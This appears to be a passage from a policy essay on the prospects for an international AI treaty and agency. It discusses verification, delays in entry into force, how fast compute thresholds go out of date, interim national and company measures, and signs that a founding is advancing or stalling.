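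Martin and Kelly are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier AI. Even if they are right about the methods, governments must still let the auditors in. Governments have done this before when they were frightened enough. Finke points out that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted inspections they might otherwise have thought too expensive or too damaging to their sovereignty. However, the recognised nuclear powers exempted themselves, and two of them, the United States and China, would be the main states inspected under an AI treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because it opened the great powers' weapons stockpiles and private chemical plants to inspectors.

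The need for intrusive verification is a serious obstacle to a limit on training, but some useful tasks don't require it. For example, governments can share test methods and incident reports without letting anyone into a laboratory.

#### The terms may fix a lasting advantage

A permanent limit on training would preserve whatever lead the United States had when it took effect, so China might reasonably refuse. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and gained from stopping the spread of weapons. By that standard, an AI treaty may have to wait until both governments see restraint as in their interest.

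Founders can weaken this objection by making the limit temporary. None of the eight arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. For AI he recommends a fixed first period, in which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. This is short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements in an earlier study.

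Bargaining theory suggests that a fixed period would make the treaty easier to sign, because states fight less hard over terms they can soon revise. But it would also make the treaty harder to enforce towards the end. As Finke acknowledges, developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to expand, and interested parties would know when to lobby against renewal.

#### Whoever leads may gain by waiting

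A country that expects its lead to grow has a reason to delay, because it can hope for better terms later. Trump gave a similar reason in September for his reluctance to add guardrails, saying he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

Waiting is risky for the United States with a lead of seven months, because it could get further ahead but could also end up negotiating with a China that has caught up. China can also wait until it reaches parity before agreeing, so a small US lead doesn't guarantee early agreement. The incentive to wait disappears only if both governments think the risks of continuing to compete outweigh what they could gain.

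### Reasons it might not stall

#### Few states host frontier developers

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training, while the test-ban treaty needs 44 states to ratify it before it takes effect. Having only two parties makes the negotiation simpler, but if either refused, no other state could take its place, because the training happens in those two countries. If each had an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that both would agree is 25%.

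The number of relevant states may also grow. As training becomes cheaper, countries that could not build a dangerous model when the treaty was signed may be able to by the time it takes effect. Founders should therefore count the countries likely to host such models in five years as well as today's likely hosts.

#### No government has to send troops

An AI agency would avoid the arguments over bases and foreign soldiers that defeated the plans for a UN force, and it would be cheap by comparison. The American testing institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Together, the two institutes cost about $90 million a year.

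But governments can refuse to give an international body access to developers, just as they can refuse to give it troops. The United States could pay an agency's whole budget and still keep the agency's inspectors out of every laboratory in California.

#### A core could start by executive agreement

The best argument against a stall is that governments can create a useful body without a binding agreement, so founding it requires no ratification. In April 2009, about 28 weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders meeting in London set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate financial regulation. They built it from an existing forum, without a treaty. Gordon Brown chaired that summit, and Burnham hopes to follow his example on AI, according to a Politico report cited by enikos.gr.

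The comparison with the Financial Stability Board works for setting standards but not for enforcement. When the board was created in 2009, almost every member already had a national regulator with the legal power to examine banks, so the board only had to coordinate them. Few countries have a regulator with similar powers over frontier AI companies. An executive agreement could bring inspectors from two governments together, but it might not give them the legal power to inspect a company.

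#### Testing institutes already exist

The IAEA's founders had to create an inspectorate from nothing. An AI agency could borrow methods and perhaps staff from national institutes. The largest of these, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has been testing models since 2023. Burnham has offered AISI's help to companies that want an independent evaluation, and AISI was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

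That could save an agency a year or two of preparation, but the hardest questions about testing remain unanswered. The AISI wrote to Burnham in November that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The difference between the American and British budgets suggests that not every government wants its institute to do much.

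#### The 2026 incidents raised the cost of delay

Delay became visibly more harmful in 2026. Britain's cyber agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and one attack forced the welfare ministry to take services offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world couldn't wait until his own summit to act.

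Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress on global rules might become politically possible only in a crisis. The early nuclear years partly support this. Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme, but none of those proposals produced international control of nuclear weapons. A crisis can therefore get a plan discussed without getting it adopted.

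Governments also reacted differently to the incidents. Britain made AI the main goal of its G20 presidency. The United States agreed to an incident channel but still opposed global regulation two months later. Greater harm from delay speeds up the founding of a new body only if it falls on the governments that are holding out, and some of them may respond by building stronger AI of their own for defence. The incidents so far have made small agreements more likely, but there is little sign that they have made the United States or China willing to accept inspectors.

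### How far AI moves while a treaty waits

Treaties have to survive the time between signature and entry into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 224 weeks and the IAEA Statute about 39. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found in 2026 that a model led its index of general capabilities for a median of about seven weeks before another overtook it. Dividing by seven gives:

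224 ÷ 7 = 32 changes of leader

39 ÷ 7 ≈ 6 changes of leader

These figures give a sense of scale and aren't a forecast. Some models lead for much longer than the median, so the average lead is probably longer than seven weeks and there are probably fewer changes of leader than estimated. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one and may come from the same company. The pace could also change, especially if governments began to limit training before the treaty took effect.

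Better training methods matter more for a treaty, because they let developers train more capable models within any fixed compute limit. The table applies the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues estimate to their proposed ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Wait before the treaty takes effect | A fixed 10²⁴ limit then allows what had taken | Limit needed to stay equally strict |
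|---|---|---|
| 39 weeks, as for the IAEA Statute | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at signature | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 224 weeks, as for the Chemical Weapons Convention | About 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signature | About 9 × 10²¹ FLOP |

After the shorter wait, negotiators could correct the limit above which runs are banned without much trouble. After the longer wait, the corrected limit would be lower than 10²² FLOP, the level at which their draft starts to require approval for a run. The lower limit would also undermine the monitoring, because an unregistered cluster of 16 H100 chips would reach it in less than a week, compared with about two years for the original limit.

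A founding treaty should therefore not set a threshold that only an amendment can change. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler would revise it as often as every couple of months, as Scholefield and colleagues report. At a threefold yearly rate, a threshold becomes three times looser in a year and about 20% looser in two months. The EU's AI Act leaves revisions of its threshold to the EU's AI Office, and a treaty could similarly give the job to a technical body.

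That doesn't work if each of two members can veto every change. Founders could instead write in a rule that the limit falls by two thirds each year unless the members agree to keep it. Blocking a decision would then tighten the limit. But an automatic limit may eventually cover harmless work, and a state that wanted to stop its rival's research could refuse to correct it.

Negotiations before signature would add more time. Plans for an AI treaty seldom forecast how long the talks would take, so the best guide is past negotiations, which vary widely in length. Negotiators spent roughly two years on the Council of Europe's AI convention, according to GPPi, a research institute in Berlin. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent talks.

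If serious talks on a frontier AI treaty began in January 2027 and lasted two years, the treaty would take effect in about October 2029 if countries ratified it as quickly as the IAEA's statute, or April 2033 if they took as long as they did with the chemical weapons treaty. If the talks lasted nine years, it would take effect in about October 2036 at the IAEA's pace. The talks might go faster if governments became alarmed. But two years is an optimistic guess for a treaty with inspectors and limits on training, since the Council of Europe's convention has neither.

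### When delay is useful

Some delay may be useful. Researchers can't yet measure with much confidence how dangerous a model is, and a treaty written in a hurry could regulate the wrong thing for decades. It could also give a few governments or officials a great deal of power before anyone has worked out how to restrain them.

An American order from June 2026 shows the danger of acting without good procedures. After a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard, the government told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models. The company could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how it could be reviewed. An international agency with the power to halt training would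 face the same questions, and a company in Brazil or India might have even less chance of a hearing.

But waiting leaves power with the leading companies and their home governments, which will go on making these decisions alone unless governments reach an agreement. Waiting also won't improve the rules unless somebody uses the time to improve the tests and write the procedures.

Founders can start work on inspector training, chip records and appeals while leaving disputed thresholds open, as the chemical weapons commission did with its rules on mixtures. They have strong reasons to wait before setting permanent limits or creating new powers to punish, but little reason to delay incident reporting, which is easy to change if the first version turns out badly.

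### What can work in the meantime

**National law** can compel a company to hand over information, which no existing AI body can do. California and the European Union already have binding rules for developers, while the American federal process is voluntary. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that developers confidentially notify a regulator before releasing a model with serious cyber capabilities. Wiblin sees enough support from both parties in Congress for laws against chip smuggling and the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He thinks tighter chip controls would also strengthen America's negotiating position if it ever wanted a treaty with China.

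A country's laws don't reach a developer that trains and sells its models elsewhere, and a government may hesitate to restrict its own companies while foreign rivals remain unrestricted. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the Manchester compact fails, Britain could reach the end of 2027 with neither an international agreement nor a domestic AI law.

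**Company commitments** are faster still. OpenAI and Anthropic check who is using their strongest cyber tools and can cut off access, and some developers now give independent evaluators the same access as their staff. But each company writes its own criteria and can withdraw a promise when a competitor gets ahead, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they have left the developer's control.

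Interim bodies such as the AISI, the UN panel and the channel between Washington and Beijing can agree on test methods, train people and define what counts as a serious incident, all of which would help a later agency. They can't carry out verification themselves, because none of them can demand access to a developer in another country.

### Signs that a founding is advancing or stalling

The best signs are actions that would cost a government something if it didn't want the body.

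| Task | Sign of progress | Sign of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Washington or Beijing sends written comments on a specific inspection power | New drafts repeat general principles, or each power insists that the other go first |
| Members and seats | The Netherlands, South Korea and other chip producers help write the text | Either power tells countries to choose between rival groups |
| Voting | A majority can set the agenda, even if limits on training need wider consent | One member can keep an item off the agenda |
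| Staff, money and access | A signed agreement lets named inspectors into a named data centre, and their budget lasts several years | All testing remains voluntary, and institutes' budgets stay flat |
| Taking effect | States with frontier developers ratify, or change their laws so that they can | The total number of ratifications rises while the same host states are missing |
| Interim work | Both powers use the incident channel and agree on what they must report | Officials keep meeting without defining an incident |

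Several scheduled events will show whether these signs appear. The UN General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, mainly to build support for the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact from September 2027, and the Manchester summit is at the end of that November. A draft of the compact that names an inspecting body and its funders would be a good sign at any point before the summit. If governments are still discussing only the four principles by the summer of 2027, they will probably sign a declaration in Manchester and leave the agency for later.

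The earliest sign will be how governments respond to the AISI's proposed standards around the Miami meeting. If the US or Chinese government asked to change a particular test, or who carries it out, that would show it had at least considered using the test on its own companies. Praise would be weaker evidence, because either government could offer it without committing to anything.
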